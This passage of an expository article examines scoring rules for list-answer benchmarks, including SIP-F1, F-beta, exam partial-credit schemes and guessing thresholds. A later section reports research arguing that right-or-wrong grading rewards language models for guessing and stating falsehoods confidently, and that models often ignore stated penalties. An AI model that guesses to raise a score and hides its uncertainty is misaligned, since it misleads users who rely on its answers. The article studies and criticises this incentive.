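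The real results varied even more. Piérard and colleagues examined 53 videos on which about 60 programs had tried to separate moving objects from the background. The midpoint β ranged from 0.29 to 22.79, and it was between 0.5 and 2 for only 35 of the videos. When precision and recall ranked a pair of programs differently, F1 ranked the pair the same way as F-beta at the midpoint β 78% of the time on average. Ranking by precision or recall alone would match 50% of the time, and on the worst video F1 matched 52% of the time.

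One example is a medical imaging contest to identify ruptured brain aneurysms. The organisers ranked entries by F2 because they considered finding dangerous aneurysms more important than avoiding false alarms. Among the 16 distinct results on the leaderboard, F2 gave exactly the same order as recall, so precision had no influence on the ranking. Any β above about 1.51 would have given the same order. The midpoint between the precision and recall rankings was β = 0.426, which happens to be close to the 0.41 that corresponds to Γ = 6. To give recall four times the weight of precision in the ranking, the organisers would have needed a β of 0.914.

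F2 may still be the right choice. If a missed aneurysm is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the organisers have a reason to keep those weights even when the resulting order matches recall. "Optimal" in this method means halfway between two rankings, and that halfway point depends on which models are in the contest, not on how much harm each error does.

The midpoint can even work against a benchmark meant to discourage padding. Piérard and colleagues propose a shortcut of setting β² to the total number of false positives across all models divided by the total number of false negatives, which came close to the midpoint in most of their tests. If the models add more wrong items than they omit correct ones, β is above 1, so each wrong item counts for less than an omission. In terms of F1-Γ, the more the models pad their answers, the lower Γ would be.

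## Capping every imperfect answer

The settings β and Γ determine how imperfect answers rank against each other. The second setting in SIP-F1, the cutoff λ, determines how far they all fall below a perfect answer. The full rule, from Xiao and colleagues, is:

SIP-F1 = 1 if the answer set equals the correct set

SIP-F1 = λ × F1-Γ otherwise

With λ = 0.6 and Γ = 6, the running example, in which A and B are correct, gives these scores:

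| Answer | F1-Γ | SIP-F1 | Lost to the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conservative {A} | 0.667 | 0.40 | 0.267 |
| Aggressive {A, B, C} | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Gambling {A, B, C, D} | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| All wrong {C, D} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An imperfect answer has an F1-Γ below 1, so its SIP-F1 is below λ. The cutoff removes 40% of the answer's score, so nearly perfect answers lose the most points. An answer with nine of ten correct items and nothing wrong drops from 0.947 to 0.568. The one omission takes 0.43 off a perfect score instead of 0.05, which also raises the value of a guess that might complete the list.

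Xiao and colleagues object that ordinary F1 gives 0.67 to an answer that omits half of the correct items, and they want a wide gap between perfect and flawed answers. But their main argument for SIP-F1 is that a false discovery can mislead a whole line of research, while a cautious non-answer only delays it. This argument supports a high Γ but not a low λ. The cutoff lowers the conservative answer's score more than the aggressive one's, which narrows the gap between them from 0.267 to 0.16.

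A low cutoff makes more sense when only the full set is useful. If a company is recalling contaminated food, a list that omits one contaminated batch leaves dangerous food on sale.

### The order of imperfect answers stays the same

The cutoff does not change the order of imperfect answers or the ratios between their scores. In the running example, the conservative answer scores 1.67 times as much as the aggressive one at every cutoff above 0.

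SIP-F1 is also a weighted average of exact match and F1-Γ:

SIP-F1 = (1 − λ) × EM + λ × F1-Γ

A perfect answer scores 1 on both parts, and an imperfect answer scores 0 on the exact-match part. At λ = 0 the rule is exact match, and at λ = 1 it is F1-Γ with no cutoff. The default λ of 0.6 gives exact match a weight of 0.4.

When Xiao and colleagues raised the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.8, the conservative answer's score rose from 0.20 to 0.533 and the aggressive answer's from 0.12 to 0.32. They call the metric stable for λ between 0.4 and 0.7 and Γ between 4 and 8, because the aggressive answer's score stays below the conservative answer's score of 0.40.

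However, the conservative answer scores 0.40 only when λ is 0.6. With Γ = 1 and λ = 0.4, it scores 0.267, and the aggressive answer still beats it with 0.32. Comparing the aggressive answer's score with a fixed 0.40 could therefore make a low λ seem to correct for padding, although only Γ affects which answer ranks higher.

### How the cutoff reorders models

The cutoff can change the order of models, because models differ in how much of their score comes from perfect answers. A model's average over a benchmark is

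average SIP-F1 = E + λ × P

where E is the share of questions it answers perfectly and P is the total F1-Γ of its imperfect answers divided by the number of all questions.

Suppose every question has two correct options. Model X answers half of the questions perfectly and gets the rest entirely wrong, so it averages 0.50 at any λ. Model Y answers 30% perfectly and gives the conservative answer to the rest, so it averages 0.30 + λ × 0.7 × 0.667. At λ = 0.6, Y leads by 0.58 to 0.50. They tie at λ ≈ 0.43, and X leads below that. The tie is inside the range that Xiao and colleagues call stable, but X leads at λ = 0.4 and Y leads at λ = 0.5.

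Now suppose that Y gives the aggressive answer instead of the conservative one. The table compares both versions of Y with X.

| Scoring rule | X | Y, conservative | Y, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.767 | 0.86 |
| Cutoff only (λ = 0.6, Γ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.636 |
| Weight only (λ = 1, Γ = 6) | 0.50 | 0.767 | 0.58 |
| SIP-F1 (λ = 0.6, Γ = 6) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.468 |
| Exact match | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

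The aggressive version of Y scores much higher than X under F1, and still scores higher when only the cutoff or only the weight applies. It scores lower than X under SIP-F1, which applies both.

That result is hard to defend as a penalty for wrong answers. If X's failures all look like {C, D}, X averages one wrong option and one missed correct option per question, while Y averages 0.7 wrong options and misses none. X ranks higher because its errors fall in answers that score 0 however many wrong options they contain, while Y's errors fall in answers that would otherwise be perfect. X is better for someone who needs completely correct answers and gets little use from the others, but Y is better for someone who checks each item separately.

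The cutoff at which two models tie depends on how far one leads in exact match and how far the other leads before the cutoff:

λ at the tie = exact-match lead / (exact-match lead + the other model's lead in F1-Γ)

With Γ = 1, this formula requires only exact match and average F1, which many benchmarks publish. In the DeepSearchQA results, GPT-5 High Reasoning led Gemini 3 Pro Preview by 2.85 points in fully correct answers but trailed by 3.62 points in F1. They would tie at a cutoff of 0.44, so at 0.6 Gemini would still lead, 68.7 to 67.7.

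The cutoff would reverse the order of the two models on Fan and colleagues' game questions. LongVU led Claude-4.6-Opus by 8.05 points in F1 but trailed by 16.64 points in exact match. The models would tie at a cutoff of 0.67, so a cutoff of 0.6 would put Claude ahead, 43.1 to 41.3, without any extra weight on wrong items.

Exact match and F1 can also rank methods differently when F1 measures word overlap between an answer and the correct text. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), one question-answering method had the higher F1 on a set of 1,000 questions and another had the higher exact-match score.

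Before SIP-F1, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) also combined partial credit with a bonus for perfection. It tested AI agents on 175 tasks in a simulated software company and awarded points for reaching checkpoints. Half of an agent's score on a task was its share of the points, and it received the other half only if it passed every checkpoint. An unfinished task therefore earned half of its progress, equivalent to a λ of 0.5. This scoring was meant to credit progress while strongly encouraging agents to finish.

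Readers can calculate a model's score without such a cap if they also know its rate of perfect results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in those tests, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. The 9-point difference came from unfinished tasks, where the cap halved its credit, so it would have scored 48.3% without the cap.

SIP-F1 keeps the score of each imperfect answer below 0.6. Xiao and colleagues write that it keeps all flawed models below 0.6, but a model's average can be higher if some of its answers are perfect. A model that answers half of the questions perfectly can average almost 0.80. In general, the limit is 0.6 + 0.4E, where E is the fraction of questions answered perfectly, and published scores can be checked against it.

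### Exams that pay extra for the last correct judgement

Vietnam's national school-leaving exam, reformed in 2025, uses a similar rule. In one part of the exam, each question has four statements that candidates must judge true or false. A candidate who gets three right receives 0.50 points, not 0.75.

| Statements judged correctly | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official points | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
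| Proportional credit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Official points as a share of proportional credit | – | 40% | 50% | 67% | 100% |

SIP-F1 multiplies all imperfect answers by the same λ, while the Vietnamese rule lowers the multiplier with each mistake. Under that rule, the fourth correct judgement is worth as much as the first three together.

In *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 632 questions from 21 of the official exams. On the true/false questions, they compared the official points with proportional credit, the score a benchmark reports when it gives accuracy per statement. The official points were lower for every model, with gaps ranging from 0.020 points per question for GPT-5.5 to 0.159 for InternVL3.5-8B.

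Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly but got all four right on only 81.0% of the questions. It earned 0.884 points per question, 0.042 less than it would have earned with proportional credit. On the 2025 History exam, the official rule lowered its standing from the 90th to the 77th percentile among 481,293 candidates. A small difference in marks can produce a drop this large, because official marks move in steps of 0.25 on a ten-point scale and one step near the middle of the distribution can shift a candidate by several percentiles.

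The official mark depends on how the errors cluster as well as on accuracy per statement. At Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy of 93.5%, a model could earn anything from 0.869 to 0.932 points per question. Sonnet 5 earned 0.881, which is 0.003 less than Qwen3.5-27B, although it judged more statements correctly. The test has fewer than 100 of these questions, so this difference is no evidence that Qwen is the better model, but it shows how the rule can reverse a ranking by accuracy.

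On the 2026 Biology exam, Nguyen and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B with a fixed response of "true, true, false, false" to every question. Both got 11 of the 16 statements right. Qwen got 3, 2, 3 and 3 right on the four questions and earned 1.75 points, while the fixed response got 2, 4, 1 and 4 right and earned 2.35.

The fixed response did well partly because 14.5% of the official answers follow that pattern, compared with 6.25% if all 16 patterns were equally common. It scored higher than the expected average for independent guesses on 18 of 20 exams. A rule that gives a large bonus for complete answers therefore needs an answer key in which no pattern is overrepresented.

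A candidate who flips a coin for every statement can expect 0.306 points per question:

(1 × 0 + 4 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 + 1 × 1) / 16 = 0.306

The numbers 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get zero to four statements right. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the 0.306 expected from coin flips is more than the 0.25 expected from guessing on a question with four options and one correct choice, if both questions are worth one point. It is well below the 0.50 expected from the same coin flips with proportional credit, but above the 0.0625 expected with exact match.

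A French medical exam on reading research papers uses similar steps. Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025), in *CareMedEval dataset*, turned 534 of its official and practice questions into a benchmark. An answer earns 1 point if it is perfect, 0.5 if it differs from the key by one option, 0.25 if by two, and 0 if by more.

The French and Vietnamese rules both cap imperfect answers at 0.5, but neither penalizes a wrong item more than an omission. The conservative answer {A} and the aggressive answer {A, B, C} each differ from the key by one option, so both earn 0.5. Only a separate penalty on wrong items, such as Γ, would give the conservative answer a higher score.

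The French rule can change whether a model is judged good enough. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.84 but an exam score of 0.68, just below the 0.70 that students need. Always choosing the three most common option letters scored 0.55 on F1 and 0.20 on the exam.

These steps can have nearly the same effect as a single multiplier, as they did for two other models in the test, GPT-4o-mini and Medgemma-27B. Medgemma led in exact match, by 0.28 to 0.25, and GPT-4o-mini led in F1, by 0.75 to 0.73. Assuming that F1 is an average over questions, multiplying the F1 of every imperfect answer by 0.6 would give both models 0.55. Their exam scores were also equal, at 0.50. Because the published figures have only two decimals, the multiplier that produces a tie could be anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.8.

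### A ceiling only for grave errors

The French exam also scores an answer 0 if it omits an option marked as essential or includes one marked as unacceptable, however good the rest of the answer is. In the benchmark, 23 questions have essential options and 19 have unacceptable ones. SIP-F1, by contrast, applies the same cutoff to a harmless omission as to a dangerous mistake.

*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) caps scores only for serious errors. The benchmark has 230 real requests for financial information and analysis. A response earns up to 100 points for meeting criteria written for that request, then loses points for errors according to their severity.

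| Severity | Points lost | Ceiling on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3 | None |
| Major | 12 | None |
| Critical | 25 | 60 |
| Fundamental | 80 | 20 |

One question is how Nvidia's share price relates to its price-to-earnings ratio, and whether the price can rise if the ratio doesn't. Quoting a current share price without a date is a major error. Defining the ratio as earnings divided by price is a critical error. Claiming that the price can't rise unless the ratio does is a fundamental error, because it gets the central point of the question wrong.

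In a worked example, a response about a cryptocurrency fund earned 92.5 points on the criteria but wrongly described the fund as actively managed. Zhou and colleagues classed this as a major error, so the response lost 12 points and scored 80.5. A multiplier of 0.6 for any imperfection would have cut the 92.5 to 55.5. If the error had been critical, the deduction would have reduced the score to 67.5 and the ceiling would have lowered it to 60.

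The ceilings lower scores by less than the table suggests, because the deductions already lower the scores of bad responses. If a response also loses positive points because of an error, Zhou and colleagues reduce the deduction by that amount, so a response with one critical error can have at most 75 points before the ceiling applies. The ceiling of 60 therefore removes at most 15 points. A response with a fundamental error can have at most 20 points after the deduction, so the ceiling of 20 never changes its score.

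A ceiling can also tie answers that a multiplier would keep in order. Two responses with critical errors that would have scored 62 and 70 both score 60 under the ceiling. But a ceiling doesn't change scores that are already below it. If SIP-F1 used a ceiling of 0.6 instead of its multiplier, the conservative answer would score 0.60 and the aggressive one 0.40, a gap of 0.20 rather than 0.16.

Zhou and colleagues compared their scores with the judgements of financial experts, using pairs of responses whose order changed when an additional fact check was included in the score. Experts agreed with the final score on 66.1% of these pairs and with the score before the fact check on 19.9%. A simpler rule that subtracted 8 points for every hallucinated claim matched their judgements on 54.7%. This supports grading errors by severity, but it doesn't test the ceilings, which were part of the score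 both before and after the fact check.

Severity-based ceilings also require rating how serious each error is, whereas SIP-F1 needs only an answer key. In AgenticFinBench, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash writes the criteria and assigns the severity levels before it receives any response. It also judges whether a response contains any of the listed errors. Its judgments matched the experts' final decision on 85% of the errors checked, about as often as two experts agreed with each other.

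Borderline decisions matter most when they can lead to outright rejection. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), experts scored each response from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, and a 0 on any of them led to automatic rejection. Grounds for a 0 included fabricated data and fundamental mathematical errors. On the three dimensions where the grounds were less clear-cut, a second reviewer had to raise a 0 to a 1 if the expert's written explanation described only a fault that warranted a 1.

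## When adding an uncertain item pays

A scoring rule ranks finished answers against a key, but a model has to choose its answer without the key, using only its confidence in each item. A rule that ranks {A} above {A, C} therefore doesn't always reward stopping at A, because the uncertain item might be B, which is correct.

The guessing threshold measures this incentive. It is the probability of being right above which adding an uncertain item raises the expected score. Suppose a model is certain of A and gives its next candidate a probability p of being correct. If the score of {A} alone is known, adding the candidate pays when

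p × (score if right) + (1 − p) × (score if wrong) > score of {A}

Solving for p gives

threshold = (score of {A} − score if wrong) / (score if right − score if wrong)

### One item missing from a known total

Suppose the question states that exactly two options are correct. A right guess completes the answer and scores 1 under every rule, while a wrong guess leaves one right item and one wrong one.

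| Rule | {A} alone | Wrong guess added | Guessing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIP-F1 (λ = 0.6, Γ = 6) | 0.40 | 0.133 | 0.31 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Standard partial credit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| F1-Γ, Γ = 6, no cutoff | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.57 |
| F0.5 | 0.833 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Adding an uncertain item raises the average score at a slightly lower confidence under SIP-F1 than under ordinary F1, although Xiao and colleagues designed SIP-F1 to penalize speculation. Suppose a model is 40% sure of its second item. If it always adds the item, it is wrong 60% of the time but averages 0.48 under SIP-F1, compared with 0.40 if it answers only A. Each wrong answer scores well below the conservative one, as intended, but the perfect answers raise the average by more than the wrong ones lower it.

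A weight of 6 without a cutoff raises F1's threshold for adding an uncertain item from 0.33 to 0.57, while a cutoff of 0.6 without a weight lowers it to 0.14. The cutoff lowers the threshold because it makes exact match part of the score, and under exact match any chance of completing the set is worth taking.

With Γ = 6, the conservative answer scores 2λ/3 and the answer with a wrong guess scores 2λ/9, so the threshold is

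(2λ/3 − 2λ/9) / (1 − 2λ/9) = 4λ / (9 − 2λ)

At λ = 0.6, the threshold is 2.4/7.8, or 0.31. It matches F1's threshold at about λ = 0.64 and reaches 0.50 only at λ = 0.9.

Raising Γ doesn't help much. For any weight, the threshold is

2λΓ / (3 × (Γ + 3 − 2λ))

As Γ grows, this threshold approaches 2λ/3 from below. That limit is the score of {A}, which is 0.40 at λ = 0.6. Even if a wrong guess scores nothing, the choice is between a certain 0.40 and a chance p of scoring 1, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above 0.40. At λ = 0.6, Γ has to be 9 just to match F1's threshold. A designer who wants guessing to raise the expected score only when p is at least 0.5 needs λ above 0.75, whatever the value of Γ.

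F-beta and F1-Γ can also have different thresholds even when they rank single answers identically. The F-beta that matches Γ = 6 has a threshold of 0.75, compared with 0.57 for F1-Γ, because F-beta scores the conservative answer higher, which leaves less to gain from completing it.

The cutoff has a larger effect on long lists. The next table assumes that all the correct items but one are known with certainty, and that exactly one is known to be missing.

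| Correct items, N | F1 | F1-Γ, Γ = 6, no cutoff | SIP-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

When an answer already contains nine of ten correct items, adding a guess raises the expected F1 score only if the guess is more than about 47% likely to be right. The false-positive weight alone raises that threshold to 81%, but under SIP-F1 it is 24%. A wrong guess lowers the SIP-F1 score from 0.568 to 0.432, while a right one raises it to 1, so the possible gain is more than three times the possible loss.

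### When a right guess still leaves the list incomplete

If three items are correct and the model is certain of only one, a single right guess can't complete the set. Under F1, {A} scores 0.50, a right guess raises it to 0.80 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.40, which gives a threshold of 0.25. With Γ = 6, the wrong guess lowers the score to 0.20, and the threshold doubles:

(0.50 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.50

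The cutoff does not affect this result, because all three answers are imperfect and λ cancels out. In this case, the weight discourages guessing as intended.

However, the model can also guess both missing items, which makes a perfect score possible again. Suppose it has two candidates, each independently 45% likely to be right. Under SIP-F1, {A} scores 0.30. Adding one candidate lowers the expected score to 0.28, but adding both raises it to 0.33. Adding both improves the expected score if each candidate's probability is above 0.41, while adding one requires a probability above 0.50. Without the cutoff, the threshold for adding both is 0.54, which is higher than the threshold for adding one.

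### When the answer may already be complete

Many select-all questions don't state how many options are correct. In such a question, option A may be certain and option B uncertain. If B is wrong, {A} alone gets a perfect score, and adding B lowers it.

The score of {A} now also depends on whether B is correct. If B is correct, adding it raises SIP-F1 from 0.40 to 1, a gain of 0.60. If B is wrong, adding it lowers the score from 1 to 0.15, a loss of 0.85. Adding B therefore raises the expected score when 0.60p > 0.85(1 − p), or when p is above 0.59. Under F1 the gain and the loss are both one third, so the threshold is 0.50.

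| Rule | Three correct, one guess added | {A} may be complete |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No effect | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| SIP-F1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Standard partial credit | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| F1-Γ, Γ = 6, no cutoff | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| F0.5 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The cutoff increases both the reward for completing a partial answer and the loss from spoiling a perfect one. Together, these effects lower the threshold from 0.69 towards the 0.50 of exact match, which leaves SIP-F1 somewhat stricter than F1.

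So Γ deters guessing when a correct guess would still leave the answer incomplete, or when the answer might already be perfect. The reward for a perfect answer cancels this deterrent when the answer is known to be incomplete and a guess could complete it. The wording of a question can therefore change whether guessing helps. Under SIP-F1, "Select the two correct statements" gives a model reason to add a second statement with only a 35% estimated chance of being correct, while "select all correct statements" may not.

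### Scores pooled over many items

Lipton and colleagues proved that, when F1 is pooled over a whole test, the best policy is to include every item whose probability of being correct is at least half the F1 that this policy achieves. A classifier whose best possible F1 is 0.80 should therefore include every item that is at least 40% likely to be correct. The proof assumes calibrated probabilities, meaning that 40% of the items given a probability of 40% are correct.

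Each included item adds 1 to the F1 denominator whether it is right or wrong, and adds 2p to the numerator on average, where p is the probability that it is right. Including an item therefore raises the ratio only if p is more than half the current F1. The same rule gives the thresholds for a single list of known length. For example, if A is one of two correct items, {A} scores 0.667, so adding another item raises expected F1 only if its probability of being right is above 0.33.

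F1-Γ changes the denominator. A right item adds 1 to it and a wrong one adds Γ. If F is the pooled F1-Γ score, including an item in a large pool pays when

2p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) > F

which rearranges to

p > ΓF / (2 − F + ΓF)

With Γ = 1 this is F/2 again. With Γ = 6 it rises quickly.

| Pooled score, F | Threshold for F1 | Threshold for F1-Γ, Γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
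| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The formula is too strict for short lists, where a single wrong item changes the denominator a lot. For the two-item question, it gives 0.75 instead of the correct 0.57. It also doesn't include the cutoff, which affects a pooled score only if the whole test could be perfect.

More general theory supports this result. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes a family of "linear-fractional" metrics, which divide one weighted sum of the four possible outcomes by another. F-beta and pooled F1-Γ both belong to this family. *Online Classification with Complex Metrics* (2016) explains that the best classifier for such a metric includes everything above a probability threshold that depends on the metric.

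Each row of the table compares two different models, because a model that makes any mistakes has a lower F1-Γ than F1. An example from Lipton and colleagues allows a comparison on the same answers. Including every item in a large batch, where each is 50% likely to be correct, gives an F1 of about 0.67 and a threshold of 0.33. The same answers have an F1-Γ of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.46, so an additional item that is 40% likely to be correct is worth including under F1 but not under F1-Γ. The weight still raises the threshold, but by less than in the table.

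The example also shows that, under an F-measure, whether an item is worth including depends on the other items in the batch. An item with a 10% probability falls well below the threshold in this batch, but Lipton and colleagues point out that it is worth including if it is the most likely item available. Weak models therefore have the lowest thresholds and can gain the most from guessing.

This explains why the medical tagging system from the same paper overused rare tags. It assigned "Platypus" to more than a third of the articles because its best possible F1 for that tag was about 0.0005, and its threshold was half of that. When Lipton and colleagues maximised F1 pooled over all tags, they saw no such irregularities. The threshold then depended on the score for the whole test, so a tag the system could barely predict no longer had its own very low threshold.

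Γ doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a fraction b of all items is correct and a model with no information includes a random fraction c of them. In a large pool, its F1-Γ is

2b / (b + Γ(1 − b) + b/c)

The last term in the denominator shrinks as c grows, so the score is highest when the model includes everything, no matter how large Γ is.

### Right-or-wrong grading and confidence targets

Exact match has a threshold of 0 on the two-item question because a wrong guess doesn't lower the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive to guess helps explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" always scores 0. Whatever a model believes, some guess has at least a small chance of being correct, and so a higher expected score than abstaining.

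Kalai and colleagues argue that developers select and tune models to score well on tests that reward guessing, which favours models that guess rather than express uncertainty. They reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Its ten-point scale may still score "I don't know" at 3 or 4, below the 5 or 6 given to a fair answer with some factual errors. The researchers say a few extra hallucination tests can't correct this while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

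A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), added an experiment in which four models answered 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. It also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors for all four models but also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. With one point deducted for each error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. This supports the claim about incentives, although it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current models those incentives cause.

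F1 is a partial remedy. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, combines the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly into an F-score:

F-score = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + 2 × incorrect + unanswered)

This score can encourage a model to guess even when it is less than 50% sure, which is the threshold the paper warns about. An attempt adds 1 to the denominator whether it succeeds or fails, so the rule from Lipton and colleagues applies, and guessing helps when the chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 0.40 gains from any answer that is more than 20% likely to be right.

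Results for GPT-5-mini from Kalai and colleagues fit this rule. With no instructions about scoring, the model answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. Its F-score was 0.234, which puts the threshold at about 12%. When told never to abstain, it answered almost everything. Correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. That is below the threshold, and the F-score fell to 0.220 even though accuracy rose to 21.8%.

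Evaluators still disagree about which incentive to use. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, uses F1 for SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, so that "abstention is neither free nor fatal". According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead tells models that a wrong answer carries no penalty and reports plain accuracy.

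Kalai and colleagues proposed that benchmarks state a confidence target t in each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The penalty follows from the target. Answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 a penalty of 3, and 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for a target of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, the figure used in the 2026 version.) Giving t points for abstaining and none for a mistake creates the same incentive.

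The same formula can convert guessing thresholds into penalties. On the two-item question, F1-Γ without a cutoff has a threshold of 0.57, equivalent to deducting 1.33 points for a wrong guess, and SIP-F1 has a threshold of 0.31, equivalent to deducting 0.44 points. With the cutoff, even a false-positive weight of 6 deters a completing guess less than the one-point penalty that Kalai and colleagues associate with a target of 50%.

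Kalai and colleagues see two reasons to state the target. First, a model can't adjust to a penalty that evaluators apply only when scoring. Second, a single model could be best at every stated target, but if the target is unstated, the best model depends on how much caution the evaluator wants. They call the ability to adjust to the stated target "behavioral calibration", and evaluators can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets.

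No single instruction to include items above a given confidence would match SIP-F1, because its threshold varies. It is 31% when one of two items is missing, 50% when a right guess still leaves the list incomplete, and 59% when the answer may already be complete. A fixed deduction for each wrong item avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the rest of the list.

One limit of confidence targets, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a test without a stated target is closer to ordinary use. Their analysis also sorts responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining, and counts a long answer with a single falsehood as an error. In their 2025 paper, they note that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination in such answers, which partial-credit scores for lists are meant to measure.

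### Do models follow a stated target?

Stating a target only helps if models act on it, and the evidence so far is mixed. In the SimpleQA experiment, all four models abstained more often at higher targets. But without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, so each would have done better by never answering.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science and found that they almost never responded to penalties stated in the prompt. The penalties for a wrong answer went up to 100 points, and at that level guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 99%. The models still typically abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%.

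*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives some evidence against one possible explanation, that models have no usable sense of their own confidence. With no stated target, Gemma 3 27B tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%, and it abstained more as the instructed target rose. Its confidence was also strongly related to its error rate.

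In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) to separate the effect of the target from the effect of offering a way to abstain. At a target of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher target should have raised it.

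Moon then told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they no longer had to assess it themselves. They still barely responded to the target, averaging 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. These models are much smaller than the ones Kalai and colleagues tested, so the result may not carry over, but it shows why a high abstention rate alone is poor evidence that a penalty is working.

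## Blank answers and penalties that subtract points

When a question asks for a list, a model can abstain by giving no items. This never earns credit under an F-measure, because any answer without a correct item scores 0 at every setting. In the running example, where A and B are the correct options out of six, a blank answer and {C, D} both score 0.

A model that knows nothing about the question therefore loses nothing by guessing. If it picks one option at random, it picks A or B a third of the time and scores 0.40 under SIP-F1, for an average of 0.133. Raising Γ to 1,000 wouldn't change that average, because a single pick is either correct or already scores 0. The guessing threshold is 0.31 for a model that is certain of one of the two correct options, but 0 for a model that knows neither.

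This tie conflicts with Xiao and colleagues' own case for SIP-F1, that a false discovery does more harm than a cautious non-answer.

Pooling the counts over a whole test breaks the tie between blank and wrong answers. Suppose a model answers one two-item question perfectly and knows nothing about a second two-item question. With Γ = 6, leaving the second question blank gives a pooled F1-Γ of 4/6, or 0.667, while answering it with two wrong items gives 4/18, or 0.222.

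### What a blank answer earns

A blank answer has a precision of 0/0, which is undefined. Its F1 is still 0 when computed from counts, but mean precision depends on how the benchmark treats blanks. If a model answers half of the questions perfectly and leaves the rest blank, its mean precision is 0.5 if the benchmark counts blanks as 0, and 1 if it drops them from the average.

The count version also fails when a question has no correct items, for example because none of the listed options applies. A blank is then the only right answer, but its F1 is 0/0. Under SIP-F1's definition it earns 1, because the answer set equals the correct set. Scoring software that returns 0 for undefined scores would mark the blank wrong.

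Suppose 10% of a benchmark's questions have no correct items. A model that leaves every answer blank averages 0.10 under SIP-F1's definition and 0 under the other convention. If a model estimates a 30% chance that no option is correct, a blank has an expected score of 0.30 under SIP-F1's definition, so guessing can lower the model's expected score.

A blank can mean "none of these" or "I don't know", and only the first is a claim about the question. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, describes metrics that first sort questions into those a model should answer and those it should decline. A model then gets no credit for declining a question it should have answered. A list benchmark could tell the two meanings of a blank apart by asking for an explicit "none" when no option applies.

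### Negative marking

Exams with negative marking discourage guessing by subtracting points. On a question with n options and one correct choice, a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1/(n − 1). With four options, the deduction is a third of a point. A blind guess is right with probability 1/n, so its expected score is

1/n − (n − 1)/n × 1/(n − 1) = 1/n − 1/n = 0

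On average, a blind guess then scores no more than a blank, but an educated guess still scores more. A candidate who rules out one of four options and picks from the other three can expect 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.11 points. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 1/n, so the deduction matches what Kalai and colleagues' formula gives for a confidence target of 1/n, which is only 10% with ten options.

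Many AI benchmarks lack even this mild deterrent. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four widely used benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, give no credit for declining to answer.

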